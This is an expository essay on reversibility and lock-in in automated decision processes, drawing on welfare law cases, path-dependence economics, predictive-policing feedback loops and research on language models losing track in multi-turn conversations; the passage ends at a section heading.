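# Reversibility and Lock-In in Automated Decision Processes

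## What it means for a decision to be reversible, and for whom

An automated decision process is a sequence of steps in which software makes, or largely settles, a decision about a person or a task. Welfare agencies use these processes to check who still qualifies for a benefit, lenders to score loan applications, and employers and landlords to screen applicants. Software agents built on language models also edit files, book tickets and move data. A later step usually takes the output of an earlier one as given, so a wrong database entry can lead to a failed check, then a refusal, then a lost home. A decision path is the series of interpretations, decisions and effects that leads from the first input to a person's current situation.

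Reversibility is the extent to which somebody can undo such a path. Its opposite is lock-in, a state in which changing course has become so difficult that it rarely happens, even when another course would be better. American courts have argued since at least 1970 over whether repaying a wrongly stopped benefit puts the claimant back where she was. Often it does not, because the office that can correct her record may have no means of repairing the harm done to her.

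### A tenant and a data match

In an invented case, a tenant pays her rent with housing benefit. In week 1 the benefit agency checks its claimants against payroll records, and the matching software attributes another woman's wages to the tenant because they share a name and a date of birth. Her benefit stops the same day. She appeals but cannot pay the rent while she waits, and in week 8 the landlord evicts her and lets the flat to another family. In week 12 an official reads the appeal, sees that the wages belong to somebody else, restores the benefit and pays her the arrears from the day it stopped.

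The agency has fully reversed the decision in its records. The claim is active and the payments total what they would have been without the match, so an auditor who checked only the ledger would find a complete correction. The tenant now has the rent money, but other people live in the flat and the tenant is sleeping on a friend's floor.

Something close to this happened to a disabled American worker named Eldridge, though officials, not software, made the decision. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he had recovered, and the federal government stopped his disability payments. According to LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a brief of the resulting case, the dissent pointed out that he then lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession. The law entitled him to back payments if a later review found him still disabled. In *Mathews v.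 Eldridge*, Powell (1976), writing for the US Supreme Court, accepted as at least plausible that wrongly stopping the payments would hurt him "in a way not recompensable through retroactive payments". That was enough for the courts to hear his case, but he lost on the merits. According to the Social Security Administration's *SSR76 23 oasi 33*, which summarises the ruling, the Court reasoned that the burden of a hearing before every disputed termination would outweigh the benefits.

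### Five questions

Whether a decision is reversible for a given person depends on what can still be restored to its earlier state, who has the authority to restore it, how long they have to do so, who bears the burden, and what effects remain afterward.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration after a software agent has changed something. There must be a full record of the prior state, the actor must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The agency's ledger meets all three conditions. The tenancy fails the last one because the landlord acted on the missed rent, and by week 12 restoring the old state would mean evicting the new family. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced a small version of that conflict with text files. They let an agent edit a file, let a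 second writer edit it afterwards, and then restored the saved original. In all eight trials, this erased the second writer's work along with the agent's edit. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but had to stop and defer when both changed the same line. The tenancy is like the same-line case because the flat has only one lease.

An official who restores a benefit has no power over the recipient's landlord. Authority is split in this way whenever one organisation uses another's output. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, describe the case of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas. The Red Cross turned her down for a job because a background report listed a drug charge against a different Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint, which produced the report, said it could not alter the sources it drew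 its data from. Taylor then found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her, one of which had a stated policy of never changing its records when told of an error. Each firm could at best correct its own copy, and none could give her the job.

Whether a decision can be reversed also depends on when the correction comes. The regulations set one deadline, and the person's circumstances set another. Eldridge had six months to ask for a reconsideration, while the tenant had eight weeks before she lost her flat. A correction in week 7 would have saved her home, but the same correction in week 9 could save only the money. Delay also weakens the person who has to press for the correction. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, an earlier Supreme Court ruling on welfare payments, Brennan (1970) observed that stopping aid during a dispute may take from an eligible recipient "the very means by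 which to live while he waits", and that the daily search for subsistence then makes it harder to fight the welfare office. The people who most need to appeal can therefore be unable to do so, even when they have the right.

While a dispute runs, the claimant carries the risk of error if payments stop, and the agency carries it if they continue. Brennan conceded that the state would probably never recover money paid to people who turned out to be ineligible, since they would have nothing worth suing for, so the agency faces an irreversible loss too. The Court put the risk on the state in 1970, for recipients who were destitute by definition, and on the claimant in 1976, for a disability benefit that, as the government had argued, did not depend on financial need. That difference may not justify the two outcomes, given that Eldridge lost his house to foreclosure after his benefits stopped.

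Residue is the harm or change that remains after an authority has formally reversed a decision. For the tenant it includes four weeks without a home, whatever she borrowed, and an eviction on file. The next landlord's screening software may pick up that record, which can start a new path. Rubel and colleagues describe how a report with little information did this kind of damage. Carmen Arroyo wanted to bring her severely injured son Mikhail to live with her, and the manager of her apartment complex had software called CrimSAFE check him. The report indicated disqualifying criminal records without giving their date, nature or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but the manager refused him. Rubel and colleagues add that employers and landlords rarely overturn decisions based on faulty criminal background reports, even after someone has identified the fault. They take this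 from a consumer law organisation and give no figure, so it is better read as practitioners' experience than as a measured rate.

### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

A decision or effect is *reversible* if someone with the authority to do so can restore the earlier state in time and without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. The stop would have been reversible if the agency had caught the false match on day 2 and released the payment before the rent fell due. An effect is *compensable* if nobody can undo it exactly but a further act, such as a refund or a correction, can acceptably make up for it. A late fee that the tenant paid in week 3 and got back with interest in week 12 would be compensable. An effect is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it or compensate for it without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. Losing that particular flat is irreversible for the tenant once another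 family has settled in it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinctions for software agents' actions: a newly created file that the agent can delete is reversible, a booked ticket that it can cancel for a fee is compensable, and a settled payment is irreversible.

The weak point in these definitions is the word "acceptable". In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the "principal", the actor whose authority and recovery tools are being assessed, decides whether the leftover difference is acceptable. That works well enough when the person giving the order also lives with the result. In a benefit office they are different people, and the agency can accept twelve weeks' arrears as full settlement when the tenant has good reason not to. The United Nations' guide for companies, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines the standard by the situation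 of the people affected. It treats harm as irremediable to the extent that there are limits on returning them to a situation the same as, or equivalent to, the one they had before, and it counts money only so far as it helps do that. On this test, the arrears remedy the harm only to the extent that they help the tenant find a home.

The standard requires an equivalent outcome, so a decision can be at least partly reversible even though nobody can give back the lost weeks. A similar flat at a similar rent near the same school, found in week 13, would largely meet it, but the weeks in between would still be lost. Because reversal can be partial, the three classes are better thought of as regions on a scale.

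Canada's federal government grades automated decisions partly by how reversible and long-lasting their effects are. In April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had four impact levels, from decisions with effects that are often "reversible and brief" to those with effects that are often "irreversible and perpetual", and it required a human to make the final decision at the higher levels. Departments determine the level with a mandatory questionnaire. The May 2026 version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 20 impact questions, which cover reversibility and duration among other matters and together carry up to 52 of 169 risk points.

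It is good that the item is included, but the method has two limits. Departments score each type of decision, so the same score covers a tenant with savings, who can be compensated for a twelve-week stop, and a tenant without savings, who cannot. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they do not know the answer, so an office that has never found out whether people recover from its decisions will score that question as if they did.

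### Revise, fork, exit

People have three ways to leave a bad path. One is to *revise* a decision, which means changing it either from its original date or only from now on. The official in week 12 revises from the original date, so the tenant is owed arrears. If the official had revised the decision only from week 12, payments would have restarted, but the tenant would not have received the ones she had missed.

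To *fork* is to start a second path from an earlier point while keeping the first. In week 2 a caseworker might reopen the claim as it stood the day before the match and pay benefit on it provisionally, while the match result stays on file and an investigator calls the employer. If the wages turn out to be the tenant's, the agency returns to the first path and tries to recover the provisional payments. If they are someone else's, it drops the first path and the tenant never misses her rent. Keeping both paths open costs the agency money but gives it what economists call option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves room to act on information that arrives later.

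To *exit* is to leave a process for another route, or for none. The tenant could give up on housing benefit and apply to a charity's hardship fund, or move in with her sister and stop claiming. Exit helps only as much as the alternative does, which may be very little for someone with no other income. People also need to know they are in a process before they can choose to leave it. In the background-check industry, the employer or landlord buys the report, and Rubel and colleagues note that US law lets a reporting company leave the subject uninformed if it maintains strict procedures to keep its information complete and up to date.

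### Three things that can lock

Lock-in can apply to one person's outcome, the rule or model that produced it, or an institution's dependence on that rule. The table shows how each might look in the tenant's case, with some further invented detail.

| What locks | In the tenant's case | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|
| One person's outcome | She has lost the flat | The new family's lease, her debts, the eviction on file |
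| The rule or model | The software treats a shared name and date of birth as proof of identity | The work of writing, testing and approving a stricter rule |
| The institution's dependence | The agency no longer employs the staff who once checked claims by hand | Budgets, contracts and lost skills |

An agency can be entirely free to change a system even when the people it has already harmed cannot recover. Different parties control the rule and its outcomes, and changing the rule affects only future decisions. The agency could add a third identifier to the match in week 13, perhaps in an afternoon, and next month's claimants would be safer, but the change would have no effect on the landlord. The agency's statement that it has fixed the problem can therefore be true of the rule without being true of any outcome the rule has already produced.

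In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a rule changed quickly. When New York welfare recipients sued, neither the state nor the city had to give notice or a hearing before ending someone's aid. Both adopted procedures for doing so after the suits began and, judging by Brennan's account, before any court had ordered it. A household whose aid had stopped the month before got no protection from the new notice requirement, though it could still recover wrongly withheld money at a later hearing.

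Conversely, a person may be able to reverse a decision but not the rule behind it. Eldridge could ask for reconsideration, a hearing, a further review, and finally a court ruling, and he might have won back his payments at any stage. But the procedure that had stopped them without a prior hearing would have stayed the same. The head of the department had the legal authority to change it, but Powell thought it unrealistic to expect him to consider substantial changes at the request of a single claimant. People can therefore keep winning appeals for years while the source of the errors remains unchanged.

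Dependence is harder to see from outside, and it can outlast a known defect in the rule. ChoicePoint held enough accurate information, including Taylor's address and Social Security number, to tell the two women apart. But the product the Red Cross had bought was designed to return an "instant" result from bulk data and did not use that information. Background-check firms commonly work this way, with little or no manual review. It is unclear whether this is lock-in in the strict sense, because Rubel and colleagues do not show what a slower, more careful product would have cost, and the firm may simply have preferred the fast one. Distinguishing lock-in from preference requires examining how the arrangement arose and considering path dependence, in which the order of early events affects which later outcomes occur.

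## How early events narrow later choices

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after George Pólya, and it is about the simplest process in which early chance events have a permanent effect.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blacks is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. A thousand draws are as likely to include 20 reds as 500. In any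 one run, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The share of red balls in the urn settles because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. The first draw adds one ball to two, while the hundredth adds one to 101. Before the first draw, the final share of red could be anything. If the urn holds 70 red and 32 black balls after a hundred draws, the final share has about a 95% chance of lying between roughly 60% and 77%.

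In the urn, what matters is how many balls of each color are drawn early, not their order, because drawing red then black leaves the same urn as drawing black then red. In markets, order can matter even when the totals are the same.

### Two technologies and a threshold

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled two technologies, A and B, that compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half the buyers, the R-types, start with a preference for A, and the S-types start with a preference for B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to Arthur, in *Increasing Returns*, before the *Economic Journal* published a version in 1989. The encyclopedia article by the economic historian Douglas Puffert,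 *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical example, which comes to this:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

An S-type initially gets 2 units less from A than from B, but each adopter in A's lead reduces that gap by 0.1 units. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, S-types choose it too. From then on, every newcomer picks A and its lead keeps growing. In general, if an S-type's starting payoffs are a from A and b from B, and each adoption adds s, then A locks in when its lead exceeds (b − a)/s. Likewise, B locks in once R-types start choosing it over A.

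Suppose 21 R-types and 21 S-types come to this market. If they alternate, neither technology ever leads by more than one and the market splits evenly. If all the R-types come first, A leads by 21 when the first S-type arrives, and all 42 buyers choose A. The buyers and their preferences are the same in both cases.

When buyers arrive in random order, A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability until it crosses a threshold in either direction. This takes 441 adoptions on average if indifferent buyers keep to their original preference. Both technologies start with an equal chance of winning, but a lead of 10 gives A a 74% chance. After lock-in, small subsidies no longer change what buyers choose. When A is 50 ahead, an S-type needs a subsidy of more than 3 units to choose B, and an R-type needs more than 7. Arthur pointed out that this puts a government that wants both technologies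 to survive on a "razor-edge", because a subsidy large enough to revive the loser may drive out the winner.

So far neither technology is better for everyone. In a variant that Puffert also reports, all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each. The first buyer takes A, since 10 is more than 4, and so does everyone after. After 90 buyers, A is worth 19 to the next one, but B would have been worth 31 if those 90 had chosen it instead. Each buyer chose the better option available at the time, but the group still ended up with the worse technology.

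### Where increasing returns come from

Early events narrow later choices partly through learning, because producers get better at making something the more of it they make, and users find its faults. The need to coordinate also narrows them. George Stephenson built his railways to a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle, and later companies copied it so that their trains could run on connecting lines. According to Puffert, over half the world's railway routes now use this gauge, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one.

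Expectations can also lock in a standard before it has any real advantage. If buyers think a standard will win, they choose it, and it wins. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that even rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. Money already spent on a machine, a sunk cost, does not make the machine more useful to the next buyer. It keeps an inferior machine in use because the owner compares only its running cost with the full cost of a replacement, but this effect alone lasts no longer than the machine's working life. The railway gauge, by contrast, outlasted every original rail and wheel because each replacement part had to fit the parts around it.

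The economic historian Paul David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the argument to organisations. Shared experience gives people matching expectations, so they can coordinate without central direction, and the codes and channels through which an organisation passes information resemble long-lived equipment. In a benefit agency, for example, caseworkers know what a match flag means, forms have a box for it, and the appeals office has built its routine around it. Switching is expensive partly because replacing the matching rule would mean changing all of these at about the same time.

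### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent the years after 1867 rearranging his machine's keys so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines, and rivals soon offered more sensible layouts, some on machines without typebars.

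Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Changing a machine's keys cost less than retraining typists, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY. David compared this to an urn with stronger feedback than the simple one. In such an urn, one colour eventually takes the whole share, but nobody can predict which. He also thought the industry had chosen the wrong layout. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had suggested that retraining typists on the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, would pay for itself within ten days.

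The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed that last claim in 1990. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind it were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman puts it closer to 10 per cent. Even at that figure, retraining does not appear to be worth the cost. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. The keyboard is therefore poor evidence that lock-in does much damage, but it is better evidence that timing can decide a winner, because Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about typing instruction. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did so in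 the years that mattered.

Liebowitz and Margolis's larger objection was that path dependence does not by itself prove a market failure. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) separates three degrees of it, using the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats. Path dependence is first-degree if the two formats were equally good and chance picked VHS, since early events then had a lasting effect but did no harm. It is second-degree if Beta turned out to be better but nobody could have known this when the first buyers chose. People might regret the result, but they acted efficiently on what they knew. Third-degree path dependence requires that a better arrangement is or was feasible, and that people knew enough to reach it but did not. Only this third degree would count as a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that it happens often, because somebody can usually profit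 by preventing it.

In the variant of Arthur's model in which B is eventually better, a company that owned B could pay each of the first 20 buyers just enough to make B worth as much to them as A, at a total cost of about 63 units. Later buyers would prefer B without being paid. Once B had 90 adopters, it would be worth 21 units more to each new buyer than A would be with no adopters, and the company could charge new buyers part of that difference.

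Puffert replies that the company would have to know B's later payoffs in advance, and in the historical cases people mostly did not. No one owned the railway gauge, either. He notes that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses. He reports that David thought the third degree was incoherent. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David maintained that the policy implications were subtler than the critics had presumed.

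For decisions about people, the most important of these questions seems to be who loses. British railways kept using small, badly braked coal wagons until after the Second World War. Replacing them and related equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and yielded a social return of about 24 per cent a year, according to research that Puffert cites. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law made railways carry them or pay heavy compensation, so the railways' own return was too low to justify the change. Nationalisation changed the ownership, and a remedy soon followed. A benefit agency can be in a similar position. If it pays for a stricter identity check while claimants suffer the losses from false matches, keeping the loose rule can save the agency money but cause greater losses overall.

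### Decisions that create their own evidence

In Arthur's model, a technology actually improves as more people adopt it. In some automated decision processes, the feedback comes through an organisation's records instead. One decision determines where the organisation looks, and the next relies on what it found there.

Suppose two police districts, labelled red and black, have the same amount of crime. Each morning the patrol software draws a ball from an urn to choose a district. On one day in ten, whichever district it chooses, the patrol finds a crime and the software adds a ball of that colour. Days without a find leave the urn unchanged, so the process is exactly a Pólya urn if those days are ignored. The first few finds alone can cause patrols to settle at 80% in one district and 20% in the other. Four-fifths of the recorded crime will then come from the more heavily patrolled district.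 Every entry will be true, and an analyst who had only those records could reasonably think the allocation was right.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) and showed that unequal crime rates make the problem worse. If a patrol finds crime on 11% of days in the red district and 10% in the black, the software should arguably send slightly more patrols to red. In the long run it sends nearly all of them there, because extra patrols find more crime, which leads the software to send still more patrols.

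They proposed a correction that changes the data fed to the prediction software, not the software itself. When a patrol finds a crime, the system draws a second ball from the urn and records the crime only if its colour differs from the first. With patrols split 80 to 20, it records a fifth of the crimes found in the heavily patrolled district and four-fifths of those found in the other. The patrol and recording rates cancel out (0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8), so additions to the urn depend only on how often a patrol finds crime. Districts with equal rates converge on an even split, and districts with rates of 11% and 10% converge on about 52 to 48. In their model, crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback but do not remove it. The correction assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record the same conduct in both districts. If officers are stricter in one, the correction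 will treat the result as a difference in crime.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published version of the PredPol algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the areas it targeted with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm concentrated on areas where the police had already made many drug arrests. The study was a simulation, and Oakland's police did not use the algorithm to direct patrols.

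A later field trial gives some reassurance on a different question, whether an algorithm leads to more racially biased arrests than human analysts do. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised experiment in Los Angeles in which officers patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm on some days and by analysts on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found the company that sold the algorithm. The analysts also worked from police records, so the trial could show that the software was no worse than existing practice, but not that either was free of feedback over several years.

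### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it was meant to predict. Organisations often respond by retraining the model on newer data, but this changes outcomes again, which raises the question of whether the cycle ever ends.

A hypothetical benefit office forecasts how many overpayments it will find per thousand claims and hires investigators to match. It would find 20 with no extra investigators, and each overpayment in the forecast adds enough checking to find 0.5 more. If the office retrains its forecasting model every year, each new forecast is 20 plus half the last one. Starting from 20, the forecasts go to 30, 35 and 37.5, and approach 40. A forecast of 40 is exactly right every year, but what the office finds depends on the staff it hired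 because of the forecast, so the forecast does not show how many overpayments exist. If each forecast overpayment led to 1.2 more instead of 0.5, the forecasts would rise from 20 to 44 to 72.8 and keep growing until the office ran out of claims or money.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which the cycle settles in much more complicated models. Let ε measure how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, and let β limit how fast the slope of that function changes when the data or the model changes. Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 in the benefit office, so the condition is that each forecast overpayment leads to fewer than one more. A stable model is the best one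 for the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data that it would produce. In practice, ε is hard to measure because an agency has to change its model to see how people and officials respond.

### Six American welfare systems

Agencies can also build up one-sided evidence by counting what a system saves but not whom it harms. New York's labor department credited its unemployment fraud detection with preventing more than $36 billion of fraud. Dedyaev (2026) recounts in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that the department could not document the figure when state auditors asked, and refused to give them the data to check it independently.

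Dedyaev argues that numbers like this push welfare systems from supporting claimants towards controlling them, and that reversing the shift takes a court, a legislature or a scandal. The argument draws on the political scientist Paul Pierson, who applied the idea of increasing returns to institutions. Each round of use makes it easier to stay on a path and harder to leave. To test the argument, Dedyaev examined six state and county systems at two or three points in their history, making fourteen observations in all. Dedyaev used 52 documents to score each observation on six features, including the system's actual function, the quality of its appeals, its basis in law and who bears the burden of false positives.

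The drift appeared in function, appeals and codification (how firmly the law ties people's entitlements to the system). Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, which officials had presented as a way to deliver benefits quickly, began automatically labeling claimants as fraudsters, and appeals became practically inaccessible. New York turned an emergency tool from 2020 into permanent infrastructure. The state's score for appeals stayed the same, but appeals got worse in practice, with fraud findings that required no proof of intent. Illinois law came to require a managed-care system that now covers about 80% of the state's Medicaid recipients. The system treats a recipient's failure to respond as consent to the plan its algorithm selected, and the choice is fixed after ninety days.

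The evidence on how hard reversal is comes mostly from Michigan. A single administrative decision in 2013 started the automated fraud accusations, which reached about 40,000 people. A legal settlement and new legislation followed in 2017, a state supreme court ruling in 2022 and a $20 million compensation settlement in 2024. Dedyaev says the reversal took nine years, but these interventions span seven years, and 2013 to 2024 is eleven. In the same timeline, the automated fraud findings end in 2015, so the rule may have lasted about two years, with much of the remaining time spent compensating people for its effects. Starting a system will nearly always be quicker than compensating the people it has harmed, so a fairer test of a ratchet would compare the effort of switching the rule on with the effort of switching it off.

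The study is also a preprint with one coder, who chose the six cases because each showed a particular part of the proposed mechanism, so it cannot show how common drift is. More documents are available for cases where a dispute broke out. Dedyaev writes that nine years of outside pressure changed none of the six features in the case of the family screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, but also that the measures the county publicises had shifted towards support. These claims seem to conflict, because the main performance measure is one of the six features.

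Two systems began by supporting claimants and continued to do so, which may be the more useful result. Los Angeles County uses predictions to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help. A wrong prediction can give someone help they did not need, at the county's expense, but the system cannot impose penalties and gained no power to do so over four years. An experimental evaluation of the programme had not been published when Dedyaev wrote. In 2018 the Washington State legislature wrote a supportive purpose into the law on young people leaving foster care, and in 2022 it added money, both times through ordinary legislation. Writing the Illinois system into law made it harder to leave, and in Washington the same step has so far protected help for claimants in the same way.

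## How a first interpretation constrains what follows

Options can also narrow within a single case, before an organisation has built any routine around it. In the tenant's case, the wages in the payroll record could have been hers or her namesake's. The matching software recorded only the first possibility, so the official who stopped the benefit took the wages to be hers when the software had only found a match. If the tenant had written in week 2 to say that she had never worked for that employer, her file would already have listed her as earning, and a caseworker could easily have taken her letter as a denial by someone with undeclared income.

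When a decision process receives an ambiguous input, it adopts one interpretation and builds later steps on it without keeping the alternatives. A later correction is added to the first interpretation instead of replacing it. This sequence is easier to study in language-model assistants than in benefit offices, because researchers can rerun a conversation with one thing changed. An assistant normally produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A wrong guess in the second reply is therefore still part of the input for the sixth, along with any correction the user has made since.

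### Instructions given in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into short pieces. One instruction is a school maths problem about a boy who wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long the boy will need to get ready, then gives the other facts one message at a time.

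The right answer is five hours, because he gains 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers before it gets the information about melting will probably give three hours. If it then patches that answer, it might add 72 minutes to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in three hours. That gives 4.2 hours, which is still wrong because more snowballs melt during the 72 minutes. To get the right answer, the model has to discard the three-hour figure and redo the calculation.

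The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Another model usually played the user and released at most one piece per message. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, more than 200,000 conversations in all. For comparison, they also tested the models with each original instruction whole and with its pieces listed in a single message.

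Every model did worse on every task when the pieces of an instruction came one by one, and scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the pieces came in a single list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to lower scores. Translation was an exception, as two models translated a document about equally well whether it came whole or two sentences at a time, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one.

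The models mainly became less consistent. A model's score in its better runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The gap was still about 30 points when the models' randomness was set to its minimum. Laban and colleagues attribute this to small differences in early replies that grow over later ones, much as a few early buyers could tip Arthur's market.

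They also sorted the Python and maths conversations by when the model first offered a complete answer. In the other four tasks, models nearly always did so at once. The average score was 30.9 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and it rose with each later fifth, to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4. Every model scored higher when it first answered in the last fifth than in the first, although three scored lower in the last fifth than in the fourth. The timing was not randomly assigned, so harder problems or a different mix of tasks could account for part of the difference.

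The length of the answers is better evidence that models patched their earlier answers. In the split conversations, each new attempt tended to be longer than the last. Even the correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model had the full instruction from the start.

Laban and colleagues then tried repeating the user's facts, with these average scores on four of the tasks:

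| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction, whole | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In both the second and last rows, the model gets every fact in one message just before its final answer, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when that message came at the end of an existing conversation that still contained its earlier guesses.

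Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem because the simulated user always supplied enough information in the end, which real users may not. But the simulated user only revealed facts. A real user who saw "three hours" might object at once, which could make the loss smaller.

### Newer models

Models released since then still lose accuracy, though by how much depends heavily on the task. Two of the original researchers returned to the problem with a colleague. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated facts that arrive late from facts that the user changes and from a switch to a related task. GPT-5.5 got these percentages right:

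| What happened in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two facts arrived late | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| The user changed two facts | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| The user switched task twice | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six of these changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

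Providing facts late now does little harm in maths but lowers search scores by 19 points, possibly because the model has already used its effort looking for the wrong thing. The samples range from 200 maths problems to 50 software repairs, so a four-point difference in the last column represents two repairs. Three other models scored zero on software repair after all six changes. Tack and colleagues found that several models used up their allowance of tool calls on that task, which is a different failure from misreading the user.

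Restating the user's full current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the six original tasks on five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in the rerun, compared with about 28 in the original experiment, based on the average of its six task scores. Some of the apparent improvement since the original experiment must therefore come from differences between the tests. They also limited every reply to 1,000 tokens (word fragments), which may have affected models that write out long reasoning.

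*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a widespread loss in performance on 750 questions among systems that look up documents before answering. For some systems, much of the loss appeared as soon as the researchers reworded a question into clues, before any conversation took place, so splitting up a request does not fully explain it.

### Taking out the earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies keep it to a mistaken reading, removing them should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* In one, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". With the earlier reply in its context, the model carried a setting over from the UMAP code into the new program, where it caused a bug. Without that reply, the model wrote correct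 code.

Huang and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.2, either the full conversation or a shortened version, and had GPT-5 judge which response was better. One-sentence summaries of past replies often worked better than the replies themselves. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. About 36% of users' later messages needed no history, which helps explain why so much of it could be removed. In the main test, the past replies came from the original chat logs, so the models were mostly reading another system's words. When Huang and colleagues gave models their own replies instead, keeping only the user's messages often worked about as well as keeping everything.

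Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply in their split conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of those changes would probably have happened on a plain rerun, since identical runs sometimes gave different results. Scores for software commands rose by 22 points. Scores for Python functions fell by 13, presumably because a half-written program is often worth keeping.

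They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome, though some of this was luck because each conversation had about six chances to improve. More than half of all replacements changed nothing. A reply's position barely predicted whether replacing it would help, and early replies mattered only slightly more than late ones. A first reading can constrain everything after it, but a conversation can also go permanently wrong later, such as at the fifth message.

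### Finding the misread message

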